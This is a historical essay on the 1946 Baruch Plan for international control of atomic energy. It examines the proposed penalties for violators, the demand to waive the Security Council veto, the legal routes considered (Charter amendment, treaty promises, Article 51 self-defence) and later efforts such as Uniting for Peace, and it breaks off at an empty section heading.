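# Baruch's punishment clauses and the demand to waive the Security Council veto

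## What plan did Baruch inherit, and what was the veto?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War, presented it on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the United Nations had set up that January to negotiate on the subject. Only the United States then had atomic bombs. Most of the plan came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American study of March 1946 whose central idea was an international authority that would own or run every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon. Baruch added punishments for violators, which the treaty would fix in advance, and a rule that no great power could veto them.

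Baruch's demand would have limited the veto, the power the UN Charter gave each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) to block any Council decision that was not procedural. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, the talks were at an impasse by the end of 1946, and in 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. Anyone drafting an agreement that binds a permanent member, whether on nuclear weapons or on advanced AI, still faces the problem that the violator may be able to veto its own punishment.

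### A commission under the Security Council

The Commission grew out of two declarations. On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, whose countries had worked together on atomic energy during the war, offered to share basic atomic science with other nations and proposed a UN commission on control. They would hold back the industrial details because running a reactor required much the same knowledge as making a bomb. They promised to release those details only once there were "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards" (Truman Library, 1945), though no one had yet worked out what enforcement would consist of.

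In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, James Byrnes, Ernest Bevin and Vyacheslav Molotov, took up the proposal in Moscow. They readily agreed to create a commission but argued over which UN body it would answer to. The General Assembly decided by majority, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out that most members leaned towards Washington. In the Security Council, a single Soviet vote could block anything of substance.

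The usual account is roughly right that the choice of the Council was a Soviet condition, but Bevin had the same idea first. On 17 December, five days before the Soviet delegation circulated its draft, he told Byrnes that he thought the Commission should report to the Council, and Byrnes replied that this would enable the Russians to use the veto (State Department, *Record of Conversation, Prepared by the United Kingdom Delegation*, 1945). Molotov wanted more than reporting. His memorandum, printed with the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945), would have attached the Commission to the Council to "work under its direction".

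Byrnes agreed that the commission should report to the Security Council but resisted letting the Council direct it. He feared that a commission of eleven representatives, placed under a Council of the same eleven states, might be unable to proceed without a positive instruction. Molotov answered that security was the most important side of atomic energy and that the Charter gave the Council primary responsibility for it. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record Bevin's compromise, which was that the Council might send the commission special instructions "on matters affecting security". On 28 December the New Zealand Herald, in *Control of Atomic Energy* (1945), called the extension of the veto to the new commission controversial.

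The final wording was firmer than Bevin's. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution of 24 January 1946, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems*, the Council "shall issue directions" to the Commission in matters affecting security, and the Commission is accountable to the Council for them. The General Assembly passed the resolution by 47 votes to none. It gave every Council member and Canada a seat on the Commission, and asked the Commission for proposals on four subjects: the exchange of basic science, control of atomic energy for peaceful use, the elimination of atomic weapons from national arsenals, and safeguards to protect complying states against violations and evasions.

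None of this gave the Soviet Union a veto over discussion. The Commission could only make recommendations. According to the UN General Assembly's *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946), the record of its seventeenth plenary meeting, the American delegate assured the other members that the Council's failure to act could not block the Commission's work. As a small precaution, Byrnes had also secured agreement in Moscow that the Council would approve the Commission's rules "as a procedural matter", so the veto would not apply to them. But unless an eventual treaty provided otherwise, punishing a state for breaking it would come before the Council as a question of security, subject to the veto.

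### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The American government now needed a proposal, so in January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. It included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had been at the Moscow talks with Byrnes. Acheson's committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, provided the expertise in physics. The other three were senior executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants spent seven weeks working almost entirely on the proposal.

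The consultants first considered the scheme most people had in mind, which was to outlaw the bomb, leave mines and reactors in national hands, and send inspectors, but they rejected it. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, argued that peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a government meant to do with its material. A single diffusion plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could not look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

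The consultants proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority (the Authority) would mine the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that make plutonium and enriched uranium, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Under licence, nations and private firms could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors and, eventually, some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which they could not use in a bomb without first removing an added substance by a difficult industrial process. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

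The main gain was that violations would be easier to prove. If nations could lawfully mine uranium, proving a violation would require showing where the ore went. Under the plan only the Authority could mine it, so any nation that opened a mine would be in violation from the first day. The consultants wrote that "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". The same applied to building a plutonium reactor or interfering with one of the Authority's plants. Other governments would have a clear danger signal without having to prove bad intentions.

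Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. A UN guard could be "little more than a token", so the consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country.

### What the report left out

The consultants were vague about what would happen to a government that did seize a plant. One of their criteria for a good plan was that danger signals should come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take "appropriate action", but they never defined that action. In another passage they called for preventive action against an illegal reactor "by an international agency", which they did not name. They suggested that the International Court might ask a suspected state to admit the Authority's staff, but attached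 no consequence to a refusal. They mentioned the Security Council as a possible overseer of the Authority, much as a congressional committee examines a department's budget and conduct, but gave it no role in judging violators.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states, in its chapter on the transition to international control, that the danger signals would give Americans time to take over the facilities on their own territory and "prepare for atomic warfare". The other parties would thus protect themselves without needing a decision from any collective body.

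The consultants deliberately left out sanctions. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, reports that Conant had cautioned them at the start that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One consultant later said it would have been presumptuous for technical advisers to make recommendations on so political a subject. In private, they were quite clear that a violation would probably lead to war. One of them described an imaginary country, Ruritania, whose ruler expels the Authority's staff and seizes a plant. He needs about a year to produce a bomb (an estimate Baruch would dispute), and during that year the other members attack him with conventional weapons, starting with the plant. The consultants did not discuss how the members would decide on such a war or who would direct it.

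The Department of Energy gives a second reason, that the consultants did not want to propose terms suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. This is compatible with Wu's explanation, and tact may well have played a part. But it cannot be the full explanation, because Barnard and colleagues wrote openly about evasion, bad faith and the seizure of plants, and a Soviet reader could easily have guessed which country they meant. Wu's explanation fits the text better, because the consultants described the offence in detail and left the response to the body that the Charter had made responsible for it.

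### How the veto worked

On paper, the Security Council could determine that a threat to the peace existed, order every UN member to cut off trade and communications with the offender, and authorise armed force if that was not enough. Members had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

The limit was the voting rule in Article 27(3). In 1946 the Council had eleven members, and any non-procedural decision needed seven votes (now nine of fifteen), "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Charter does not contain the word "veto", as James (2023) notes in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, but one permanent member could defeat sanctions by voting against them, even if the other ten members voted in favour.

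The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully, for instance by recommending terms. The duty does not extend to votes on sanctions or force. If a permanent member had seized one of the Authority's plants, it might have had to abstain from a vote on a recommended settlement, but it could have vetoed its own punishment or an ally's. In practice, the Council could coerce only a state that had no veto and no protector with one.

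### Why the United States had wanted it

The Western powers wanted a veto themselves and did not accept it only because the Soviets demanded it as a condition for creating the United Nations. An American plan of December 1943 already offered, as one option, a requirement that all four intended permanent members agree in votes on disputes and the use of force (France was added later). James shows that the great powers never really disagreed about having a veto, only about whether a state should keep it when it was itself a party to the case. The American and British drafts denied it the veto in such cases. Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, rejected that in September 1944, and Stalin rejected it again in a letter to President Roosevelt in December.

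The Soviet government had an obvious motive, since it expected to have few allies on the Council. But American resolve was weakening as well. In January 1945 Roosevelt said he worried about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the United States had no vote. At Yalta the following month, the Americans and British proposed that parties to a dispute should still have to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on the use of force. Molotov accepted.

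Concern about the American Senate lay behind this. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, after Senator Henry Cabot Lodge warned that membership would take away Congress's power to declare war. Roosevelt's officials wanted to avoid another such defeat. Ruth Russell, a historian of the Charter whom Wu quotes, writes that American experts tried at length to find a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. Every formula failed because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into future military action without American consent, and did not believe Congress would agree to it either.

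Some writers have called the veto mainly an American invention. James thinks this overstates the American role and prefers "multiple parentage", which seems fair given how hard Stalin fought over abstention. Exactly how much each country contributed matters little for the events of 1946, because the American government had wanted a veto over the use of force for its own reasons, and those reasons still applied.

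In 1943 Sumner Welles, then Under Secretary of State, said that no power, great or small, could have the right to veto action against itself if it pursued a policy of aggression. The United States abandoned that principle at Yalta. Sixteen months later, Baruch revived something close to it, for atomic energy alone. He was asking the Soviet Union to accept what the United States had declined to accept for itself, and Wu rightly calls the new position a significant departure from American policy the year before.

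## What did Baruch's clauses say, and could the veto lawfully be waived?

Baruch raised punishment in the first minutes of his speech on 14 June 1946, before he had described the Authority. He said the Commission must provide "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for states that broke the agreement. He returned to the subject when he set out the conditions for American disarmament, when he listed the offences, and when he discussed the veto. He was precise about which acts would be crimes but said almost nothing about how offenders would be punished. American officials were still debating that among themselves in late August.

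### The speech

In his speech, Baruch offered that the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty, and give the Authority full information on producing atomic energy. It would do so only after nations had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation, and set up "condign punishments" for violations, which the treaty would brand as international crimes. "Condign" means deserved, or fitting the offence. The punishments were thus as much a condition of the offer as the Authority itself, and without them the United States would be free to go on making bombs.

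The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) records an August discussion between Baruch's team and the American officers on the UN's Military Staff Committee. One of the officers, Admiral Turner, pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs as its part of the bargain, although the public seemed to think it had. It had promised only to "dispose of" them at a late stage, in whatever way the treaty laid down.

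Baruch then listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties:

1. having or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally having, or separating, material fit for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one.

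Baruch did not rank the violations by seriousness. His list would cover both a government that dropped a bomb and one that turned away uranium surveyors. Read literally, it would also cover a government that nationalised a licensed power station. He asked for penalties as serious as the nations might wish and as immediate and certain as possible, but he did not name any.

Baruch did suggest that the United Nations could punish individuals, on the principles that the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States were then applying in the trial of the leading Nazis at Nuremberg. But the Allies could try German ministers because they had defeated and occupied Germany. An official who had ordered the seizure of a plant for a great power would be at home under its protection, and no one could try him without winning a war or waiting for his government to fall. The threat of trial might have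 influenced a few scientists and managers who hoped to travel. Baruch named no court, and he did not return to individual responsibility later in the speech.

Baruch turned to the veto last. He said that it would be a deception to hide that anyone who wanted certain punishment had to deal with the veto. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, meaning agreements not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes. He gave speed as the reason. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left too little time for a long discussion about how to respond.

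Baruch limited the demand, saying he was concerned with the veto only as it affected this particular problem. He asked for no change in how the Council handled border wars, and he did not mention a veto over the Authority's daily work or its inspections. Other parts of the speech made the limit look less firm. He said a country giving up a winning weapon also needed a guarantee of safety against germ weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself. He also said that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. A Soviet listener could reasonably have asked whether giving up the veto on atomic punishment would lead to demands to give it up on other matters.

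Baruch also claimed that the statement the Soviet Union had signed at Moscow six months earlier implied punishment. This was a strained reading. The statement called for safeguards by inspection and "other means", which can cover penalties, but at the same conference Molotov had fought to keep the whole subject under the Security Council and its veto.

The Americans wanted to keep the veto on some atomic questions. At the August meeting General Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee certify each stage in the transition to international control. He said one merit of this was that it would keep the veto, since the committee reported to the Security Council. The United States could then have stopped the timetable for giving up its own bombs. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's closest associates, thought Kenney's suggestion was very good, at least for some of the conditions.

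### The memorandum of 12 July

Baruch had called his proposals an outline, and the other delegates soon wanted to know how the Authority would relate to the Security Council. A subcommittee under H. V. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, was given the job of finding out. A secret cable of 5 July, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), reports that the subcommittee had by then narrowed its discussion to the control measures and the Authority's relations with the UN, particularly the Council. The Americans answered in three papers, which the State Department's *Memoranda elaborating United States proposals of June 14, 1946* (1947) dates to 2, 5 and 12 July. The third covered the legal questions.

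In Wu's summary of the proposal, the Authority alone would make and carry out administrative decisions. It could also rule on breaches that did not seriously threaten the peace, and the Council could enforce those rulings as procedural matters, free of the veto. The Council would decide how to respond to serious threats to the peace, and the treaty would exclude the veto there too. These serious threats were the five offences on Baruch's list. Wu remarks that the list covered virtually every possible breach of the arrangement, so the Authority would have had few lesser ones to rule on.

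Calling a decision "procedural" would not by itself have protected it from the veto. When the great powers explained their voting rule at San Francisco in 1945, they stated that the veto would also apply to any vote on whether a question was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto the classification first and the measure afterwards, as the Soviet Union did in June 1946 in a case about Franco's Spain. States that signed an atomic treaty could have promised to accept the procedural label, but the protection would then have depended entirely on their keeping that promise.

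The Americans argued that excluding the veto did not impair the unanimity of the great powers, because states would enter the arrangement freely, and that the exclusion applied only to atomic energy. They also offered a legal basis for acting without a Council vote. Article 51 of the Charter preserves an "inherent right" of states to defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs" against one of them. An attack with atomic weapons would obviously qualify, but the Americans suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" more broadly, to include certain preliminary steps. If building a bomb, or seizing the plant to build one, legally counted as an attack, the other parties could respond at once, whatever the Council did.

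Contemporaries were unsure how much this conceded. The Spectator's *The Atom and the Veto* (1946), published a week after the memorandum, called it a compromise that would let the Russians cooperate "without abandoning the veto". According to the magazine, the Americans had deliberately left vague what would happen after a veto and had pointed to Article 51 instead. Wu describes a plan that excluded the veto outright. Both accounts can be right, because the Charter's voting rule would have stayed as it was while the treaty forbade using the veto in atomic cases, with self-defence available if a state used it anyway. The magazine called the wider definition of armed attack "sound common sense", but added that someone would still have to consider what to do if Russia refused.

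### What would happen if a great power seized a plant

If the Soviet Union had signed the treaty and its troops had seized one of the Authority's plutonium plants on Soviet soil some years later, the offence would have been easy to establish. Seizing a plant is the third offence on Baruch's list, and barring the Authority's staff from it would have been the fourth. The Authority would have reported the seizure to the Security Council, the General Assembly and every signatory, so the Soviet Union could not have kept the news within the Council.

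The Council would then vote. Without the veto it would still need seven votes out of eleven, so five members could prevent a decision by voting against or abstaining. It is less clear what they would be voting on. In June Baruch had wanted the treaty to fix the penalties, in which case the Council would only have to find that the seizure had taken place. In the July memorandum the Council was to determine the response, which would mean a debate while the violator's 12 months passed, though Baruch had said in his speech that the bomb "does not wait upon debate". The Americans never chose between the two methods in either text.

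Whichever method they had chosen, someone would have had to specify a penalty, and no one did. The obvious candidates were a trade embargo, the loss of the Authority's fuel and services, and war. States may also fail to act on an obligation fixed in advance. Members of the League of Nations had undertaken to preserve one another's territory against aggression. According to James, this commitment had almost no practical effect, because no country felt unconditionally compelled to sacrifice its own lives and money to defend another's borders.

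Under Article 43 of the Charter, members were to make agreements to put troops at the Council's disposal, but there were no such agreements. In December 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still listed them among the things to be concluded before the United States took on further commitments to disarm (McFarland, 1946). When the Military Staff Committee reported on the subject in April 1947, it had in mind a fairly small force for use against small and medium-sized states, as Kunz (1947) pointed out in *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51 of the Charter*. It did not propose one that could fight a great power. The committee, which would have directed the campaign, consisted of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, so even if the veto had been waived in the Council, the Soviet chief of staff would still have sat on the committee planning an attack on his own country.

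Baruch's team knew about the gap. John Hancock, another of his associates, told the officers in August that the delegation had not decided whether any atomic bombs should exist anywhere once the plan was in force. Baruch said he wanted the military's help with the question of how to deal with a violator if there were no bombs.

He got several answers. Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust, available to a UN force when the Council called for it. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept that, and thought the choice was between a common pool of bombs held by the UN and no bombs at all. General Lemnitzer objected that if no international body had bombs, a state would gain even more by being the first to make one. Another member of the delegation pointed out that the warning period would be very short if bombs existed, and considerably longer if all of them had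 been destroyed. Turner countered that reprisal would be quicker and more effective if bombs remained. General Cabell suggested distributing the components among several powers so that none could use them alone, and letting the Council call them in when needed. The first objection in the notes is "Big Power veto". The second is that having to assemble the parts would prevent instant use, which was the reason for keeping bombs, even if a simple majority of the Council could order it.

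The participants settled none of this. Two months after Baruch said publicly that punishment was central to the security system, his delegation had still not decided whether those carrying out the punishment would have atomic bombs.

### Amending the Charter, or promising not to vote

Evatt asked the other delegates whether they wanted to set up atomic controls with or without amending the Charter. In his own papers, he assumed there would be no amendment. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported that he still thought a new treaty would be necessary, because the Council's powers did not cover everything an atomic authority would have to do. The Council can respond to a threat to the peace, but it has no general power to run mines and reactors. He also separated enforcement, which was the Council's concern, from the administrative questions the Authority would face. The Australian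 Delegation saw no difficulty with the administrative questions, arguing in another cable that nothing about atomic energy required the Council's special voting rule to govern the decisions of a new international body.

Punishment was harder, and the thorough solution would have been to amend the Charter to change how the Council counts votes. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment and two thirds of the UN's members must ratify it, including all five permanent members. Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter, but any change it recommends needs the same ratifications. Any permanent member can therefore block an amendment that would remove its veto. An amendment would also have been hard to confine to atomic energy. Evatt had led the smaller states' fight against the veto at San Francisco only a year before, and they would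 very likely have tried again. Members have amended the Charter a few times since, chiefly to enlarge its councils, but have never narrowed the veto.

A treaty promise looked easier, because nothing in the Charter forbids a permanent member from promising not to vote against a certain kind of resolution. Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other treaties, but the veto is a right, and a state that agrees not to exercise a right breaks no obligation. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, agreed that Baruch's proposal would not have changed the veto legally. But he thought it conflicted politically with the idea of great-power unity on which the Charter rested.

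The waiver was also workable in practice, as long as the state kept its word, because the state could abstain. The Charter already requires abstention in certain disputes. Benjamin Cohen, the counsellor of the State Department, conceded in *The Effect of Abstention From Voting* (1946) that the Charter does not expressly dispense with a permanent member's concurrence in those cases, but he thought the intention clear. The Council later came to treat voluntary abstentions in the same way, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. A treaty requiring an accused state to abstain would therefore have worked without any change to the Charter.

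A treaty promise not to use the veto would have worked only until the accused state broke it by voting "no". The Council counts votes under the Charter, so a vote cast in breach of another treaty still counts. The members who had signed the treaty might have tried to treat the vote as an abstention, but the violator would have called the resulting decision void, and the text of Article 27 would have supported that claim. Any state that did not want to join an embargo would then have had a respectable excuse.

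The wronged parties would have had remedies for the broken promise, but none very strong. They could have gone to the International Court, if the treaty gave it jurisdiction. But if a state ignores the Court's judgment, the winner's recourse under the Charter is to the Security Council. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it. The parties could also have treated the treaty as ended, since, as James notes, a material breach by one side is a recognised ground for doing so. That would have freed them to build their own bombs, but they could have done that equally well if no one had promised anything about the veto.

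Both routes needed Soviet consent at the outset. An amendment would then prevent a violator from blocking the decision, whereas a promise would only make blocking it a second open violation. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's first *Report to the Security Council* (1946), written at the end of that year, includes a draft under which a wilful violator would have "no legal right, by veto or otherwise" to protection from the consequences. This wording fits the limits of a promise, and the drafters may have had those limits in mind. A treaty can take away a legal right, but it cannot stop a delegate from casting a veto. The drafters could say only that the penalties would be ineffectual if a state that had voluntarily signed the treaty could then veto them, and they did not agree even on the words "by veto or otherwise".

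Much of what Baruch wanted did not need the Council. States may generally stop trading with a violator, refuse it fuel or shut it out of a common enterprise without anyone's permission, unless they have agreed otherwise, and a treaty could have required them to do so automatically. A penalty clause limited to such economic measures could have left the veto alone. But Baruch wanted a threat that could stop a bomb within a year, which meant force, and the Charter restricts the use of force. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, a modern statement of the law, gives self-defence and the Council's authorisation as the two grounds that can make force lawful, and Baruch's threat needed one of them.

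### Self-defence as a way round the Council

Article 51 had been a way round the veto from the beginning. The great powers' 1944 draft did not include it. Kunz recounts that the Latin American governments pressed for something like it at San Francisco because they feared that a veto in the Council would paralyse their regional defence pact. The United States wrote the text that satisfied them, and the Americans turned to it in July 1946 for much the same purpose.

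Acting in self-defence has a large advantage over relying on a promise not to vote, because states need no Council decision to begin. They must report to the Council, which keeps its authority to intervene. But the Council can halt them only by a decision, which any permanent member among them can veto, so the veto would have protected the states attacking the seized plant.

The difficulty is the word "occurs" in Article 51. Kunz, writing the year after the memorandum, read the article as covering only an attack that has taken place. On his reading, a threat of aggression or an imminent attack is not enough, although most national legal systems allow a person to act against an imminent danger. In his view the article prohibits preventive war. Many governments now accept self-defence against an imminent attack. That reading would not have helped Baruch much either, because a state that seizes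 a plant a year before it could have a bomb is not about to attack.

The American answer was to let the parties agree on a wider meaning of "armed attack". This argument has some force between states that had signed, because a government that has accepted in writing that seizing a plant is an armed attack is badly placed to complain when others treat it as one. But Article 103 counts against the idea, although it did not count against a promise about voting. The ban on force is an obligation under the Charter, and a treaty that permits force where the Charter forbids it has to give way. No court ever had to decide whether the wider definition would have been a fair interpretation of Article 51 or an attempt to amend it without the formal procedure. In either case, the definition could not have bound a state that stayed outside the treaty.

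Kunz drew two other distinctions that count against using Article 51 as a penalty clause. First, self-defence exists to repel an attack, not to enforce the law or punish an aggressor, even if states exercising it may fight on to victory and impose a peace. It offers nothing between a protest and a war, so the punishment could not be fitted to the offence. Second, self-defence is a right and not a duty, so each party could decline to fight. A treaty can make it a duty among its members, as alliances do, and the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 used Article 51 in this way.

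The state that claims to be defending itself decides, in the first instance, whether an attack has occurred. Kunz warned that a vague right of self-defence could make a ban on aggressive war illusory, and a wider definition of armed attack would increase that danger. "Wilful interference" with the Authority was one of the five offences, and American officials might well have quarrelled with foreign inspectors at Oak Ridge. If every offence had counted as an armed attack, the Soviet Union could have claimed the right to go to war over such a quarrel.

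The idea survived in a weaker form that committed no one to a definition. A newspaper account of the report that the Commission adopted at the end of December, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, lists among its points that a grave violation "might also give rise to" the right of self-defence.

### Uniting for Peace

The most ambitious later attempt to get past the veto came from Dean Acheson, who had opposed Baruch's clauses in 1946 and was Secretary of State by 1949. In June 1950 the Council could back South Korea against the North only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it. After he returned in August, the Soviet veto kept the Council from doing more. Acheson took a plan to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5 as the "Uniting for Peace" resolution.

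The Uniting for Peace resolution applies when the Council fails to act on a threat to the peace because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly can then meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures to UN members, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any seven members of the Council (now nine) can call the session, and no one can veto the call because it is procedural. A majority of UN members can also call one.

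This would have met Baruch's complaint about delay, but not his demand for certainty, because the Assembly can only recommend. The International Court held in 1962 that only the Council can require coercive action against an aggressor. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended an embargo on shipping arms, oil and atomic energy materials to China, which was fighting in Korea. Governments that wanted to comply did so. Communist China did not then hold the Chinese seat on the Council, so even this embargo did not target a permanent member.

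Two crises in the same weeks of 1956 show what the Uniting for Peace procedure can do when the offender is a permanent member of the Security Council. Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their attack on Egypt, the Council called the General Assembly into session, and the Assembly demanded a ceasefire. They stopped within days, largely because the United States refused to support the pound while the fighting went on. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Hungary, and its troops stayed despite the Assembly's demand that it withdraw. The Assembly votes were similar, but a stronger power was willing to put pressure on Britain and France, while no one was willing to fight the Soviet Union. In 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly met under the same procedure and 141 states voted to demand a withdrawal, but Russia did not comply.

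### Pledges of restraint

Since 2013 some governments have returned to the idea of promising not to use the veto in some cases, without putting the promise in a treaty. That year France proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and in 2015 it launched a political declaration to that effect with Mexico. Also in 2015, a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct whose signatories pledge not to vote against a credible Council resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. By 2026 more than 100 states had endorsed the French and Mexican declaration and more than 120 had signed the code. France supports both, and the United Kingdom has signed the code. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

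Britain and France, the two permanent members that made the promise, gave up little, because neither has cast a veto since 1989. The French proposal also exempted cases in which a permanent member's vital national interests were at stake, and a state accused of building a forbidden weapon would certainly claim that exemption. Neither text is legally binding or covers violations of arms agreements.

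In April 2022 the General Assembly took a smaller step that did not depend on anyone's promise. Its president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto. The state that cast the veto may speak first to explain it, but the veto stands regardless of the explanation.

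## Why did Baruch insist on punishment, and how did it become American policy?

Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes on 17 March 1946, and the next day Truman named Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Neither the committee nor its consultants had proposed penalties, and when Baruch's group suggested them in May, both unanimously opposed them. But by the second week of June, American policy called for penalties that could not be vetoed in the Security Council. Baruch had a serious argument for them and a political position that made him hard to refuse, and it is difficult to tell which counted for more.

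### A negotiator the Senate trusted

The administration chose a financier largely for domestic reasons. Congress had not yet decided how to govern atomic energy at home, and many members wanted tight limits on sharing information about it. Wu thinks the administration hoped Baruch would give it more room to negotiate abroad, because senators trusted him with the country's security. The first signs were good. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing, once the committee had written assurance that the United States would make no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress.

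Baruch did not want to present someone else's plan. He resented the State Department's publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in late March because people might take the report for settled policy and him for a "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after talks with Truman and Byrnes, who led him to believe that his own views would count. Truman and Baruch later gave different accounts of how much authority he had. A note to Truman's letter accepting his resignation dates his service from 6 April.

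Baruch picked his own associates: the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the mining engineer Fred Searls, and the former newspaper editor Herbert Swope. Richard Tolman, who had advised General Groves during the war, became the delegation's scientific adviser.

Baruch also asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to remain available to him. Hancock did not want to keep the consultants on. He thought scientists were understandably inflexible in their own field, but did harm by carrying that habit into politics and negotiation. Both groups declined anyway, partly because they wanted to be free to speak out if Baruch took a position they disagreed with. After that, the people who had designed the Authority met only occasionally with the people who would negotiate for it.

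### Would anyone act on a warning?

On 5 April Oppenheimer came to Baruch's home to discuss the report. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system as it then was. He wanted the United States to make an honourable proposal anyway, to find out whether the Soviet government had the will to cooperate. He also seemed to have great faith that the American people would act quickly if another country broke the agreement.

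Hancock did not share that faith. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming between the wars, but the other countries had not prepared, and he doubted that the United States would have gone to war even on official information. He thought that attacking a country with atomic bombs because it had broken the rules would put a heavy strain on "the moral fibre of America", and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

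The consultants had worked hard to ensure that a violation would be obvious from the first day, and they claimed this as their plan's main advantage. Hancock doubted its value because lack of proof had not been the problem in the 1930s. The German case supports him even better than he suggested. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade, and no government used force to stop him. Japan is a weaker example. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty limiting its navy, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, so much of its later shipbuilding broke no agreement.

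The German precedent is a problem for Baruch's remedy too. Article 44 of the Treaty of Versailles said in advance that if Germany put troops into the Rhineland, the other parties would regard it as a hostile act against them all. Germany did so in March 1936, and France and Britain protested but did not fight. The violation was clear, as the consultants wanted violations to be, and the treaty had classified it in advance, much as the American memorandum of July 1946 would suggest doing for the early steps towards a bomb. The French and British governments were unwilling to risk a war, and it is hard to see how a better clause would have changed that.

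### A year, or three months?

Warning time is the interval between a visible violation and the violator having a usable weapon. The consultants estimated it at roughly a year for a government that seized the Authority's plants. Baruch said the plan gave no more than three months to a year, and that technical progress might shorten that. Wu finds the origin of Baruch's estimate unclear.

Both estimates allow for a year, so the disagreement was over the worst case, and part of it may have come from measuring different things. If a government secretly made the other parts of a bomb before seizing the plant, there would be less warning, even though the bomb took just as long to build. The end point of the consultants' year also varied. In one version, the year ended when the violator had enough bombs to be a significant threat, but in the consultant's story, the ruler of Ruritania needed about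 a year to build a single bomb. No one could check these figures against experience, because the only country that had built a bomb had done so without seizing a finished plant.

The difference between a year and three months mattered because the other governments would need time to mobilise. The war against Ruritania was conventional, and the United States was rapidly losing the means to fight one. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and about 1.4 million were still serving at the end of June. After Pearl Harbor, the Americans had needed eleven months to land an army in North Africa, even with allies already fighting. A year would have been ample against a small country and might have been enough to mobilise against the Soviet Union. Three months would have left little to use against the Soviets except the forces already in place, chiefly bombers.

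Baruch concluded that nations had to settle their response before a violation took place. This is a good argument for fixing penalties in the treaty, but a less convincing one for removing the veto, because a veto is quick. Once the violator's delegate voted no at the first meeting, the other governments would know that the Council would do nothing. They could then turn to other measures with most of the year still ahead of them, though they would have lost the Council's legal authority and might waste weeks bargaining for it. The better reason for removing the veto was that a government holding one would know, while still deciding whether to seize a plant, that it could prevent the Council from punishing it.

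### The meeting in May

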